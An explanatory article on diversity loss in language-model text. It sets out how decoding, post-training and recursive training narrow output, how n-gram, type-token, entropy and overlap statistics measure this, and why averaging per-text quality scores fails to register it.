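# Diversity loss in generated text: n-gram concentration and why average quality metrics miss it

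## How generated text is produced and scored

Diversity loss in generated text, also called homogenisation, is a fall in the variety of what a language model writes, compared with human writing or an earlier model's output. It shows more in collections than in single texts. A thousand product descriptions can each read well and still use the same small vocabulary and the same few phrases. Researchers look for diversity loss mostly by counting words and phrases, while most evaluations of model output average the scores that people or other models give to one text at a time.

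### Tokens, types and n-grams

The sentence *The rain fell on the roof and the rain fell on the road* contains 13 words in total (tokens) but only 7 distinct words (types), because *the* occurs four times and *rain*, *fell* and *on* occur twice each. An n-gram is a sequence of n consecutive tokens. The sentence has 12 two-word n-grams (bigrams), 8 of them distinct. It also has 10 four-word n-grams, 8 of them distinct, because *the rain fell on* and *rain fell on the* each occur twice.

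Richness is the number of distinct words or n-grams in a text of a given length. Concentration is the share of the text that its most frequent words or n-grams take up. Here *the* accounts for 4 of the 13 tokens, nearly a third.

The stated length matters because longer texts tend to have fewer types per token. *Words and Tokens*, a chapter of Jurafsky and Martin's textbook on language processing (2025), gives the rough rule that vocabulary grows a little faster than the square root of a text's length. A text four times as long therefore has only a little more than twice as many types. Texts also differ for reasons other than length. Shakespeare's works hold about 31,000 types in 884,000 running words, while the Switchboard collection of telephone conversations holds only about 20,000 in 2.4 million. A fair comparison first cuts both texts to the same number of tokens, called a matched budget.

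New words keep appearing, so no fixed list of whole words can cover a language. Language models therefore work with word pieces, which can be combined into words missing from such a list. Jurafsky and Martin use "token" only for these pieces and call each occurrence of a word in a text an "instance". Much of the literature on diversity uses "token" for both.

### From probabilities to words

Given some text, a language model computes a probability for every token that could come next. A program picks one of these tokens, appends it to the text, and runs the model again. The rule for picking tokens is separate from the model and has a large effect on how varied the generated text is.

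In *Large Language Models*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) give an example with a four-word vocabulary. After "So long and thanks for", the model gives *all* a probability of 0.44, *the* 0.33, *your* 0.15 and *that* 0.08. Greedy decoding always takes the most likely word, here *all*, so the same prompt always produces the same text, which tends to be generic and repetitive. Sampling draws a word at random according to the probabilities, so *that* comes up about 8% of the time. But a real vocabulary has many odd, improbable tokens. Each is rare, but together they come up often enough to produce strange sentences.

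One remedy is to adjust the temperature, τ. The program divides the model's raw scores by τ before converting them to probabilities, so τ = 1 changes nothing. At τ = 0.5 the four probabilities become 0.59, 0.32, 0.07 and 0.02. At τ = 0.1 the probability of *all* is 0.95, and those of the last two words round to zero. Halving the temperature squares the ratio between any two probabilities, so lowering τ from 1 to 0.5 makes *all* about 30 times as likely as *that*, up from 5.5 times.

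*The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) introduced the other common remedy, top-p truncation, also called nucleus sampling. The program ranks the tokens by probability and keeps the smallest set whose probabilities add up to at least p. It sets the other probabilities to zero and scales up the remaining ones so that they sum to one. With p = 0.9 in the toy example, *all*, *the* and *your* together reach 0.92, so *that* drops out, and the remaining three rise to about 0.48, 0.36 and 0.16. The number of tokens kept changes from step to step, typically between one and a thousand. An older method, top-k, keeps a fixed number of tokens regardless of their probabilities.

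A low temperature makes rare words rarer, and top-p makes some of them impossible at that step. The reason for doing this is that a model's probability estimates for unlikely words are unreliable. In *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Finlayson and Koller (2023) proved that discarding tokens below some probability threshold can guarantee that every sampled token is a genuine possibility in the language, but that any such threshold also discards some genuine possibilities. Temperature, top-p and similar choices are called decoding settings. They affect how varied a model's text is, so a comparison between models that ignores them may reflect differences in settings rather than in the models.

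### Two uses of perplexity

Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text. For a text of N tokens, it is the probability the model gives the whole text, raised to the power −1/N. *N-gram Language Models* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) illustrates this with a language of three words, *red*, *blue* and *green*, and the test text *red red red red blue*. A model that gives each word a probability of one third has a perplexity of 3, because there are three equally likely options at every step. A model that gives *red* a probability of 0.8 and the other two words 0.1 each has a perplexity of 1.89.

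Researchers originally used perplexity to test a model on human writing that it had not seen in training. This is called held-out perplexity, and lower is better. On a test set from the *Wall Street Journal*, a model that used only single-word frequencies had a perplexity of 962, while one that also used the two preceding words had a perplexity of 109. Perplexities are comparable only between models with identical vocabularies.

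Generative perplexity turns the arrangement round. A fixed scoring model reads text that another model has generated, and the text is what is under test. A low value means that the scoring model finds the text predictable, which is not obviously a virtue. Franca and Tong (2026), in *Hacking Generative Perplexity*, set out the difference in two lines. Let P be the distribution of human text, G that of the generator's text and R the model that does the predicting, with L the length of a text in tokens:

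- held-out: L × log perplexity = H(P) + D(P‖R)
- generative: L × log perplexity = H(G) + D(G‖R)

H is entropy, which is high when a source produces many different texts with similar probability and zero when it always produces the same one. D measures the mismatch between two distributions and is zero when they agree. In the first line, H(P) is the entropy of the human test text and is the same for every model, so a lower score can only mean a better match. In the second line, H(G) is the entropy of the generator, so the score improves if the generator matches the scoring model more closely or if its output varies less. The best possible score goes to a generator that always produces the one text to which the scoring model assigns the highest probability.

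Holtzman and colleagues had already seen this with GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model. They generated 5,000 passages of up to 200 tokens with each of several decoding methods and used the same model to score them. They also counted the passages that ended in a loop, meaning a phrase that occurs at least three times in a row.

| Text | Generative perplexity | Passages ending in a loop |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 12.38 | 0.28% |
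| Greedy decoding | 1.50 | 73.66% |
| Sampling, temperature 0.9 | 10.25 | 0.66% |
| Sampling, top-p 0.95 | 13.13 | 0.36% |
| Sampling, no adjustment | 22.73 | 0.22% |

Greedy decoding scores far better than other methods on generative perplexity, but its text is mostly stuck in repetition. Holtzman and colleagues concluded that the target should be a perplexity close to that of human text. Generative perplexity has still become the usual metric for diffusion language models, which refine many positions of a text in parallel and whose held-out perplexity is hard to compute. According to *Generative Frontiers* (2026), researchers in that field now report a measure of word variety alongside it because highly repetitive text can get competitive values.

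### Where repetition can occur

The loops in the table are repetition within a single text, which a reader notices at once. Holtzman and colleagues found that, for the vast majority of phrases they tried, each repetition of a phrase raised the probability that GPT-2 gave to repeating it again.

Within-prompt diversity is the variety among several answers to the same prompt. Repetition at this level is harder to see than repetition within one answer, because most users ask only once. Someone who requests ten stories about a lighthouse may get ten with the same keeper and the same storm. In the extreme case, greedy decoding produces the same story all ten times, though that story may not repeat any phrase.

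Across-prompt diversity is variety among answers to different prompts. It falls when a model uses the same boilerplate to answer a question about gardening and one about tax. *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* (2024) describes such templated structures and canned responses as easy to notice but difficult to visualise over a large collection. *Open CDLM* (2026), a benchmark for diffusion language models, uses the term "template collapse" for the extreme case, in which a model produces variants of one article with only the names and numbers changed.

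A measure of diversity within each text can miss repetition across texts. Franca and Tong built a deliberately worthless generator that cycles through the 400 most common tokens of a web corpus in order of frequency, so every output is the same gibberish. Its average word entropy within each text was 5.93, higher than the 5.48 of real web text, because it uses 400 different tokens in equal shares. Its generative perplexity of 19.6 was slightly better than the 20.7 of Plaid, a trained diffusion model with 1.3 billion parameters.

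### Post-training and recursive training

A base model is a language model that has only been trained to predict the next token in a huge body of text. It continues the text it is given, so it may extend a request instead of answering it. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Post-training*, give the example of an early GPT model that was prompted to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old and produced another request, to explain the theory of gravity to a six-year-old.

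Post-training turns a base model into an assistant. In instruction tuning, the model still learns to predict the next token, but it trains on requests paired with suitable responses. In preference tuning, the training data are judgements that one answer to a prompt is better than another. The classic method first trains a separate reward model on those judgements to give any answer a numerical score. It then trains the language model to maximise the average reward of its answers minus a penalty for moving far from the starting model. A later method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), trains the language model directly on the pairs of answers, without a separate reward model.

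In recursive training, a model is trained at least partly on text generated by earlier models. Guo, Shang and colleagues (2023) used a simple form of this in *The Curious Decline of Linguistic Diversity*. They trained a first model on human text for a task such as story writing, then used it to generate a synthetic replacement for the whole training set. They trained a second model on that replacement, used the second model's output to train a third, and continued up to a sixth. Each round started from a fresh copy of the same small base model, OPT-350M, and used only the text from the round before. Other versions keep the older data in the mix or add new human text at every round.

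Decoding settings matter more here than in ordinary use because a word that is never sampled never reaches the next training set. Guo and colleagues used a top-p of 0.9 and a temperature of 0.7 for stories, but a top-p of 0.1 and a temperature of 0.3 for news summaries. A top-p of 0.1 leaves only one candidate whenever the most likely word has a probability of at least 0.1, so decoding for the summaries was almost greedy.

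### How average quality scores are made

An average quality score is the mean of scores that texts receive one at a time. The scores come from people, reward models or general-purpose language models acting as judges.

Human raters often see one answer at a time and score it from 0 to 4 on qualities such as helpfulness and correctness. This format is popular partly because, as Jurafsky and Martin point out, it is cheaper than comparing every answer with every other. Sometimes raters compare answers instead. For InstructGPT, an early OpenAI assistant, annotators ranked four answers to the same prompt, which gives six pairs.

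Reward models turn such comparisons back into single scores. Developers assume that each answer has a hidden score z, and that the probability of raters preferring answer i to answer j is 1 / (1 + e^−(zᵢ − zⱼ)). Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two points gives 88%. Training pushes the scores of preferred answers above those of rejected ones. Developers usually build a reward model by taking an existing language model and replacing its final layer, which outputs token probabilities, with one that outputs a single number. The input is a prompt and one answer, so the score does not depend on what the generating model wrote for other prompts or in other attempts at the same prompt.

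It is even faster to prompt a strong language model to score or rank answers, as was done with GPT-4 for the UltraFeedback dataset. *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* lists accuracy, coherence and fluency among the qualities that evaluations usually cover, and treats repetition across outputs as a separate dimension.

Holtzman and colleagues collected 20 human ratings for each of 200 texts per decoding method, and combined them with a statistical comparison to human text because ratings alone leave out diversity. Asking people to judge diversity directly is also a problem. Drawing on earlier work, *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* warns that people tend to confuse the quality of texts with their variety.

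Preference tuning also pushes up the average reward, so anything the score doesn't measure is missing from the training target too, and only the penalty for straying from the starting model holds the tuned model back. For generators that work without a prompt, *Simple Diffusion Language Models Are More Effective Few-Step Generators Than Reported* (2026) observes that averaging per-text grades never penalises copying the best-graded text. Prompts force answers to differ in subject, but not in wording, sentence structure, examples or opinions. What variety can a set of texts lose while its average score holds or rises, and does the loss harm a model that later trains on the set?

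## The surface statistics and what each one counts

Surface statistics count words and phrases, regardless of meaning or quality. Their names overlap. *Is Trump's Vocabulary Poor?* (2026), which compares vocabulary measures on texts of different lengths, notes that the distinction between lexical diversity, richness and sophistication is not fully clear. The formulas are clearer than the names, and they use N for the number of tokens in a text, V for the number of types, fᵢ for the number of times type i occurs, and pᵢ = fᵢ/N for its share of the text.

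### Types per token

The most common measure is the type-token ratio:

TTR = V / N

The earlier example, *The rain fell on the roof and the rain fell on the road*, has 7 types in 13 tokens, so its TTR is 0.54. The ratio rises with each new word and falls with each repeated one. It does not depend on how evenly the text uses its words. Ten types in a hundred tokens give 0.10 whether each occurs ten times or one occurs 91 times and the other nine once each. A related measure is the share of types that occur exactly once, which *How Sampling Affects the Detectability of Machine-written texts* (2025) calls the hapax legomena ratio. In the example, *roof*, *and* and *road* occur once, so this ratio is 3/7.

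TTR falls as a text grows because later tokens increasingly repeat earlier ones, especially common words such as *the* and *of*. Heaps' law, the general form of the rough square-root rule for vocabulary growth, is V = kNᵝ, where k and β are constants fitted to the text and β is below 1. Dividing by N gives TTR = kNᵝ⁻¹, which shrinks as N rises. If β is 0.6, a text ten times as long has a TTR 60% lower.

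A smaller β means new words run out sooner. Massaro (2026), in *Literary Non-Style in LLM-Generated Text*, quotes an extreme case that J. M. Coetzee analysed in 1973. Samuel Beckett's *Lessness* uses 166 words in its first half and adds none in its second.

Massaro also compared two pairs of texts matched for size. The first pair is a ChatGPT-generated memoir and an excerpt from *The Education of Henry Adams*. The second consists of large mixed collections of model and human text. The table gives distinct items as a share of all items.

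| Text | Tokens | Single words | Four-word phrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Henry Adams | 31,002 | 0.151 | 0.989 |
| ChatGPT memoir | 31,147 | 0.074 | 0.756 |
| Human collection | 8,000,010 | 0.015 | 0.887 |
| Model collection | 8,000,005 | 0.006 | 0.688 |

Within each pair, the human text has the higher ratios. But the ChatGPT memoir has nearly five times the single-word TTR of the human collection because it is shorter.

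TTR also depends on whether it is computed for single documents or for a pooled collection. *How Do LLM-Generated Texts Impact Term-Based Retrieval Models?* (2025) computed it for each document and found higher values for model text than for human text in all its datasets. Only a pooled ratio reflects the words that different documents share, so model text can score higher than human text on single documents but lower on the whole collection.

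### A comparison that length distorted

*Mining Large Language Models for Low-Resource Language Data* (Adjovi, Eiselen and Mitra, 2026) tested how much usable text two commercial models, GPT-4o Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, produce in Hausa, which has about 80 million speakers, and Fongbe, a language of Benin with about 2 million. Both models received the same 150 prompts per language. Across six kinds of task, Gemini's average type-token ratio (TTR) ranged from 0.81 to 0.96 and GPT-4o Mini's from 0.46 to 0.71.

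Adjovi and colleagues call Gemini's higher ratio "largely an artifact of output length". Its answers averaged 18 words in Fongbe and 32 in Hausa, against 119 and 155 for GPT-4o Mini. An 18-word answer has little room for repetition, so the higher ratio may not reflect a richer vocabulary.

They point instead to absolute vocabulary, where GPT-4o Mini leads by 13,895 unique words to 3,977 in Hausa and by 8,478 to 2,427 in Fongbe. This comparison has the opposite bias, because GPT-4o Mini wrote nearly five times as much Hausa and more than six times as much Fongbe. The totals are also almost exactly 150 times the average vocabulary of a single answer, so each word appears to be counted once for every answer that contains it. Neither set of figures shows which model has the larger vocabulary. That could be determined by comparing samples of equal size, such as the same number of tokens drawn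 from each model's pooled answers.

The same bias can enter training when developers select data by a diversity score. *Diverse, not Short* (Deshpande, Ghose and colleagues, 2025) reimplemented a method that trains a model to prefer the more varied of two short stories, as measured by entropy. The method does not control for length, and the preferred stories were on average 50 words shorter than the rejected ones. The paper's alternative accepts only pairs whose lengths differ by at most five words, which left an average gap of about one word.

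### Ratios that correct for length

The moving-average type-token ratio (MATTR) slides a fixed-size window along the text, computes TTR inside the window at every position, and averages the results. The text's total length then hardly affects the result, but the window size does, because TTR depends on the length of the window. *Three Buddhist Vocabularies* (2026), a study of English translations of Buddhist scripture, used 500 tokens. *AI Brown and AI Koditex* (2025), which compares model and human text in English and Czech, used 100 to accommodate shorter texts, so the two studies' MATTR values are not comparable.

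MATTR misses any repetition at a distance greater than its window. A text that cycles through the same 200 different words in a fixed order has a 100-word MATTR of 1.0 however long it runs, although its plain TTR falls to 0.02 after 10,000 tokens. *Richness Is Not Evenness* (Srivastava, 2026) reports a similar effect in GPT-2 trained repeatedly on its own output. In one setting, TTR within 100-word windows rose from 0.75 to 0.84 while the text as a whole lost 43% of its types.

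The measure of textual lexical diversity (MTLD) turns the procedure round by fixing the ratio and measuring the length. Starting at the first word, a program tracks the running TTR until it falls to a threshold of 0.72, marks the end of a stretch, and starts afresh at the next word. In the sentence about the rain, this happens at the ninth word, the second *rain*, where 6 types in 9 tokens give 0.67. *PSI-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for simulated patients, gives the formula as

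MTLD = ½ (N / F_forward + N / F_backward)

where F is the number of stretches on a pass through the text in each direction. A higher value means that the text goes on longer before repetition pulls the ratio down. *PSI-Bench* applies the measure only to samples of at least 100 tokens because it is unstable on very short ones.

A survey, *Evaluation of Text Generation* (2020), describes a third correction, HD-D, as a measure made for comparing texts of different lengths. HD-D is the expected TTR of a small random draw from the text, usually 42 tokens:

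HD-D = (1/42) Σᵢ [1 − C(N − fᵢ, 42) / C(N, 42)]

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, so the bracket is the probability that the draw contains type i at least once. Because the words are drawn from the whole text, HD-D depends only on how often each word occurs, while MATTR and MTLD also depend on word order.

### Repeated phrases

Distinct-n applies the type-token ratio to n-grams. It divides the number of distinct words (distinct-1) or distinct bigrams (distinct-2) by the total number of generated words. *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models* (Li, Galley and colleagues, 2015) introduced it because the chatbots of the time answered almost anything with phrases such as *I don't know*. On Twitter conversations, the paper's baseline model scored 0.023 on distinct-1 and 0.107 on distinct-2, and a version that penalised generic replies scored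 0.051 and 0.270. The scores are low because each is calculated over the replies to about 2,100 messages together. Within a single ten-word reply, both ratios would usually be close to 1.

Later studies generally divide by the number of n-gram positions instead, which is N − n + 1 for an unbroken text. The sentence about the rain has 8 distinct bigrams, so its distinct-2 is 8/13 = 0.62 under the original definition and 8/12 = 0.67 under the later one. The n-gram diversity score in *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* is the sum of the ratios under the later definition for n from 1 to 4. The maximum score is 4, and the sentence about the rain scores 2.73.

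The repeated 4-gram share, or rep-4, is one minus distinct-4. *Language Model Evaluation in Open-ended Text Generation* (2021) uses the general form, seq-rep-n, to measure duplicates within one generated sequence. In *Repeated Sequences Reveal Gaps between Large Language Models and Natural Language*, Tanaka-Ishii (2026) illustrates the count with the word *banana*. Three of its five two-letter blocks (*ba*, *an*, *na*, *an*, *na*) are distinct, so it has two repetitions and a repeated share of 2/5. The first occurrence of a block does not count as a repetition, so rep-4 for the sentence about the rain is 2/10, although 4 of its 10 positions hold a phrase that occurs twice.

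In Massaro's table, rep-4 is 1% for Henry Adams and 24% for the ChatGPT memoir. Length affects rep-4 less than it affects single-word ratios, because there are far more possible phrases than words. From the Adams excerpt to the longer human collection, the distinct share falls by 90% for single words but only 10% for four-word phrases. In short texts, nearly all 4-grams are unique, so distinct-4 stays close to 1 and does little to distinguish one text from another.

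### Overlap between texts

BLEU is a score from machine translation that measures how far a candidate text overlaps with one or more reference texts. For each n up to some limit, usually 4, it takes the share of the candidate's n-grams that also occur in a reference. It then combines the shares in a geometric mean and lowers the score of candidates shorter than the reference. Zhu, Lu and colleagues (2018), in *Texygen*, turned this into a diversity measure by scoring every text s in a generated set S against the rest of the set:

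self-BLEU(S) = (1/|S|) Σ BLEU(s, all other texts in S)

A higher value means less variety.

A self-BLEU score is hard to interpret without knowing the number of texts in the set and the limit on n, because both affect the score. Each additional reference text is another chance of a match. *Generative Adversarial Networks for text using word2vec intermediaries* (2019) notes that it is unclear how many sentences Zhu and colleagues used, and uses 1,000. *A Systematic Characterization of Sampling Algorithms for Open-ended Language Generation* (2020) uses 10,000. Srivastava scores each segment against only ten others, which avoids computation that grows with the square of the set's size. The limit on n sets the longest phrase counted. One model that Zhu and colleagues trained on image captions scored 0.92 when they counted phrases of up to two words and 0.41 when they counted up to five.

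A simpler measure, the self-repetition score, counts long phrases that recur across texts. For each 4-gram in a text, a program counts how many other texts contain it. It then adds one to the sum of these counts and takes the logarithm to get the text's score. The collection's score is the average over its texts. Longer texts contain more 4-grams, so they tend to score higher.

The compression ratio leaves the search for repetition to a file compressor such as gzip. The program joins all the texts into one file and computes

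CR = original size / compressed size

A higher compression ratio (original size divided by compressed size) means more redundancy. *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* inverts this fraction in its prose, but its formula and results use the version given here. Gzip replaces a repeated string with a short pointer to its earlier occurrence and gives common symbols shorter codes. The pointers reach back only about 32,000 characters, so the order of the texts in the file can affect the result. If each word is first replaced with its part of speech, such as noun or past-tense verb, the same calculation measures repetition of sentence patterns.

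These scores also vary with text length. *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* compared 500 full news articles with the first three sentences of each. Although the same journalists wrote both, the compression ratio was 2.62 for the full articles and 2.37 for the openings, and n-gram diversity was 2.64 for the full articles and 3.04 for the openings. Of the scores compared, the type-token family correlated most strongly with length, and self-BLEU correlated only weakly. Cutting every text to the length of the shortest makes the scores comparable, but adding a source with shorter texts requires recomputing all the earlier scores. Several of the statistics largely duplicate one another, so a report does not need them all.

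### From richness to concentration

Zipf's law is one way to describe how much of a text its most common words take up, which a type-token ratio does not show. Under this law, a word's frequency is roughly proportional to 1/rankᵅ, where the most common word has rank 1, the next has rank 2, and so on. Plotting frequency against rank on logarithmic axes then gives a straight line with slope −α, and for words α is typically close to 1. A steeper line means that frequency drops faster from common words to rare ones.

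For single words, Massaro fitted slopes of −1.59 to the human collection and −1.97 to the model collection. For four-word phrases, the slopes were −0.18 and −0.38, so the model's slope was about twice as steep. But most four-word phrases occur only once, and this long flat tail strongly influences the fit. Without those phrases, the slopes were −0.50 and −0.62, a much smaller relative difference.

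The Rényi entropies describe the whole range from common to rare words with a family of numbers instead of one slope. The entropy of order α (a different quantity from Zipf's α) is

H_α = 1/(1 − α) × log₂ Σ pᵢᵅ

Four orders have names of their own:

- Order 0, richness: H₀ = log₂ V
- Order 1, Shannon entropy: H₁ = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ
- Order 2, collision entropy: H₂ = −log₂ Σ pᵢ²
- Order infinity, min-entropy: H∞ = −log₂ (largest pᵢ)

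The formulas for order 1 and order infinity are the limits as α approaches 1 and infinity. The order controls how much weight common words carry. At order 0, every type adds 1 to the sum, however rare it is. At order 2, a word that makes up 5% of a text adds 2,500 times as much as one that makes up 0.1%. At order infinity, only the most common word counts. The entropy of a given text never rises as the order rises, and it is the same at every order when all types are equally common.

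An entropy of H bits is easier to interpret as 2^H, which ecologists call a Hill number. *Assessing the Geographic Diversity of AI's Platial Representations in Image Generation* (2026) also calls it the "equivalent number of species". For text, it is the number of equally common words that would have the same entropy.

Suppose text A has 100 tokens in 10 types, each used 10 times. Text B also has 100 tokens but in 20 types, one used 62 times and the other 19 used twice each. The table gives entropies in bits, with Hill numbers in brackets.

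| Measure | Text A | Text B |
|---|---|---|
| Type-token ratio | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Richness, H₀ | 3.32 (10) | 4.32 (20) |
| Shannon entropy, H₁ | 3.32 (10) | 2.57 (5.9) |
| Collision entropy, H₂ | 3.32 (10) | 1.35 (2.6) |
| Min-entropy, H∞ | 3.32 (10) | 0.69 (1.6) |

Collision entropy takes its name from the probability that two tokens drawn at random with replacement are the same word. This probability is 10 × 0.10² = 0.10 for text A and 0.62² + 19 × 0.02² = 0.392 for text B. Text B therefore has twice the type-token ratio of text A, but a random pair of its tokens is almost four times as likely to match. Because B is both richer and more concentrated, it ranks as more diverse than A by TTR and less diverse by collision entropy, and both rankings are correct for what they measure.

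The two texts also show that comparing equal numbers of tokens does not remove every effect of length. A random draw of 10 tokens contains 6.7 types on average from A and 4.6 from B. A draw of 42 contains 10.0 from A and 13.7 from B, so HD-D ranks B higher, at 0.33 against 0.24. The order changes at 26 tokens because smaller draws from B consist mostly of its one dominant word, while larger draws from A add almost no new types. Srivastava found such a reversal in a model trained on its own output, whose text had more types than the original model's at 1,000 words and fewer at 13,000. Any claim about richness should therefore state the number of tokens compared.

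### The forms of order 2

Several older statistics are collision entropy in other units. Simpson's index is the matching probability itself, Σ pᵢ², and a common variant draws the two tokens without putting the first one back:

Σ fᵢ(fᵢ − 1) / [N(N − 1)]

This gives 0.091 for text A and 0.386 for text B. Yule's K, from a 1944 book on literary vocabulary, is

K = 10,000 × (Σ fᵢ² − N) / N²

which gives 900 for A and 3,820 for B. For texts of equal length, K falls exactly when collision entropy rises.

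Whether a higher "Simpson" score means more or less diversity depends on the version. In *How Sampling Affects the Detectability of Machine-written texts*, Simpson's diversity index is the matching probability, so a lower score means more diversity. *Effective sample size approximations as entropy measures* (2026) describes two other forms used in ecology, the Gini-Simpson index (one minus the probability) and the inverse Simpson concentration (one divided by the probability). A higher score means more diversity in both of these forms.

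Order 2 is much less sensitive to text length than order 0, because the shares of common words stabilize within a few thousand tokens while new rare words keep appearing indefinitely. If C is the true matching probability of a source, the value measured from N independent draws is on average C + (1 − C)/N, and the second term soon becomes negligible as N grows. Srivastava tested this by drawing 13,000 words at random from the word frequencies of a GPT-2 text. The sample underestimated collision entropy by only 0.013 bits, but it underestimated richness by 1.69 bits because it contained fewer than a third of the types. Tanaka-Ishii also cites earlier work showing that Yule's K stays roughly constant as a text grows. This stability also means that order 2 barely changes when rare words are lost.

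Collision entropy (H₂) also depends on both evenness and vocabulary size. If a text uses each of its V distinct words equally often, H₂ is log₂ V, which rises with V.

Repeated-phrase counts are also linked to order 2. Tanaka-Ishii derives the expected number of repetitions among T phrases as a series whose first term is ½T² Σ p², where p is now the probability of each phrase. The other terms are small as long as no phrase is very common. Dividing by T gives a repeated share of about ½T Σ p², so at first the share doubles when the text doubles in length. Distinct-n falls as this share rises, and both changes happen even if the source of the text stays the same.

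### Why words and phrases can disagree

The most common English words are function words, which hold sentences together but carry little content. In the GPT-2 text that Srivastava started from, the top ten were *the*, *to*, *and*, *of*, *a*, *in*, *I*, *that*, *it* and *he*. *The* made up 4.9% of the text, and the fifty most common words made up 44%. Because order 2 squares these shares, *the* accounts for nearly a third of the chance that two random tokens match. Single-word concentration therefore mostly reflects function words. Headlines, lists and ungrammatical fragments can lower it by leaving out articles and pronouns, even when their content is no more varied.

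Stock phrases affect these figures very little. In Massaro's two large collections, the phrase *one of the most* occurs 2,787 times in the model text and 870 times in the human text. The 1,917 extra uses of *the* make up only 0.02% of a collection of 8 million tokens, which is hard to notice when the word normally makes up about 5% of the text. A count of the whole phrase, however, shows that it is more than three times as common in the model text.

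Phrase counts depend on word order, unlike single-word counts. Shuffling the words of a text leaves its TTR, Yule's K and every single-word Rényi entropy unchanged, but destroys most of its repeated phrases. Tanaka-Ishii shuffled the characters of a novel, *The Hermit of Far End*. The original contained repeated strings of up to nearly 60 characters, but in the shuffled version repetition fell sharply as the strings grew longer. Some repetition of phrases is therefore normal in human writing, so the relevant baseline is human text of the same length, not zero.

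Many two-word phrases, such as *of the* and *in the*, are common in any English text because of its grammar. Phrases of three or more words show habits of phrasing more clearly. The ChatGPT memoir contains *as an AI* 110 times, while the most common three-word phrase in the Adams excerpt, *he could not*, occurs 22 times. Massaro reports that the rank-frequency curves of model and human text look very similar for single words but diverge for three- and four-word phrases. The fitted slopes support this only in relative terms, because in the large collections the absolute gap between model and human slopes is widest for single words.

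The concentration of single words and that of three-word phrases can also move in opposite directions. Suppose a 50,000-word text repeats one rare name a hundred times in a row. The name makes up 0.2% of the words, far below *the*, so the concentration of single words barely changes, and it falls if the text also uses fewer function words than before. But the name repeated three times makes up 0.2% of all three-word phrases, more than twice the share of *he could not* in the Adams excerpt. Srivastava found loops of this kind, including *haydn haydn haydn*, in text where single words had become less concentrated and three-word phrases more concentrated.

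### Tokenisation and language

All these counts depend on how the program defines a token. It may treat *The* and *the* as one type or two, and it may merge *walk* and *walked*. *Three Buddhist Vocabularies* removed very common words before computing TTR, which raises the ratio because those words repeat most. Counting word pieces instead of words caps the number of types at the size of the model's vocabulary, which is 50,257 for GPT-2, and counting bytes caps it at 256.

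Some of these choices affect the results more than others. When Massaro reduced words to their dictionary forms, the slopes for English changed very little. Srivastava recomputed changes in entropy on the same stored English and Hindi texts under eight representations, including words, characters, bytes and another model's word pieces. The broad pattern held in 12 of 13 distinct measurements, but the training temperature at which a given entropy turned from loss to gain shifted by up to 0.14. The English-trained word splitter also left the Hindi full stop attached to the last word of a sentence, so that word counted as a different type from the same word elsewhere. Stripping the mark removed 2% of the types.

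Absolute values are not comparable across languages. Before any training on their own output, Srivastava's models had collision entropies of 6.85 bits in English, 7.51 in German and 6.32 in Spanish, all counted in words, and 8.20 in Chinese, counted in characters. German builds long compounds and inflects its words more than English, which creates more types. But the models and books also differed, so the figures cannot be used to rank the languages. Changes within one language are comparable if the counting method stays the same.

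A diversity count can mislead if the text drifts away from the unit being counted. Srivastava trained a Chinese GPT-2 model on its own output at a raised temperature, and the model gradually stopped writing Chinese and produced fragments of Latin script. At a temperature of 1.10, collision entropy measured on all visible characters fell, because the text had moved from thousands of Chinese characters to a small alphabet. Measured on the model's own word pieces, it rose by 3.61 bits. At a temperature of 1.25, only 0.17% of the visible characters were still Chinese, so a count restricted to Chinese characters would still have produced a result, but from only 397 characters.

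Mixing languages causes a milder form of the same error. In the Fongbe study, a language detector recognised only 53% of GPT-4o Mini's answers as Fongbe, and many contained whole sentences in French or English. Each new French word counts as another type, so failing to stay in Fongbe makes the vocabulary look richer.

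## Why an average of per-text scores does not register lost variety

A little algebra explains why an average quality score can rise while the set of texts narrows.

### The mean score and the chance of a match

Take a single prompt. Let q(y) be the probability that a model answers it with text y, and s(y) the score that y receives. Over many answers, the average approaches

mean score = Σ q(y) s(y)

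The mean score is linear in the probabilities of the texts. Moving one percentage point of probability from a text that scores 7.5 to one that scores 8.5 adds 0.01 to the mean, however common the second text already is. Each such move raises the mean, and the moves can continue until only the best-scoring text is left.

The matching probability behind collision entropy applies to whole answers as well as to words. For two independent answers to the same prompt, it is

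collision probability = Σ q(y)²

The sum of squared probabilities rises more when probability shifts towards a text that is already common than when the same amount shifts towards a rare one. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) uses the inverse of this sum, the Hill number of order 2, as an effective number of choices.

Suppose ten story openings have ratings of 7.5, 7.6, 7.7, 7.8, 7.9, 8.1, 8.2, 8.3, 8.4 and 8.5. One model draws all ten equally often. A second model returns the top-rated opening in half of its outputs and otherwise draws from all ten. A third always returns the top-rated opening.

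| Model | Mean score | Collision probability | Effective choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten equally | 8.0 | 0.10 | 10 |
| Best one half of the time | 8.25 | 0.325 | 3.1 |
| Always the best one | 8.5 | 1 | 1 |

Someone choosing by mean score would pick the model with only one opening to offer.

The mean doesn't always rise when variety is lost. A model that alternates between the openings rated 7.9 and 8.1 has the same mean, 8.0, as the model that uses all ten, but its collision probability is 0.5. A model that always uses the opening rated 7.5 has a lower mean and no variety. Reporting the spread of the scores doesn't help either, because ten different openings rated 8.5 have the same spread as one of them repeated ten times.

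In practice, different texts often get the same score. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Diverse Preference Optimization*, asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for 10,000 random characters, each with a name, a city and an occupation, and gave every answer in the right format a reward of 1. More than 10% of the characters were called Astrid, but the repetition did not lower their reward.

Long answers rarely match word for word, so Skobelev and colleagues also replace the exact match with a similarity between 0 and 1, averaged over pairs of answers. This average still depends on products of two probabilities. Computing it requires comparing answers with one another, whereas a per-text score is computed from each answer separately.

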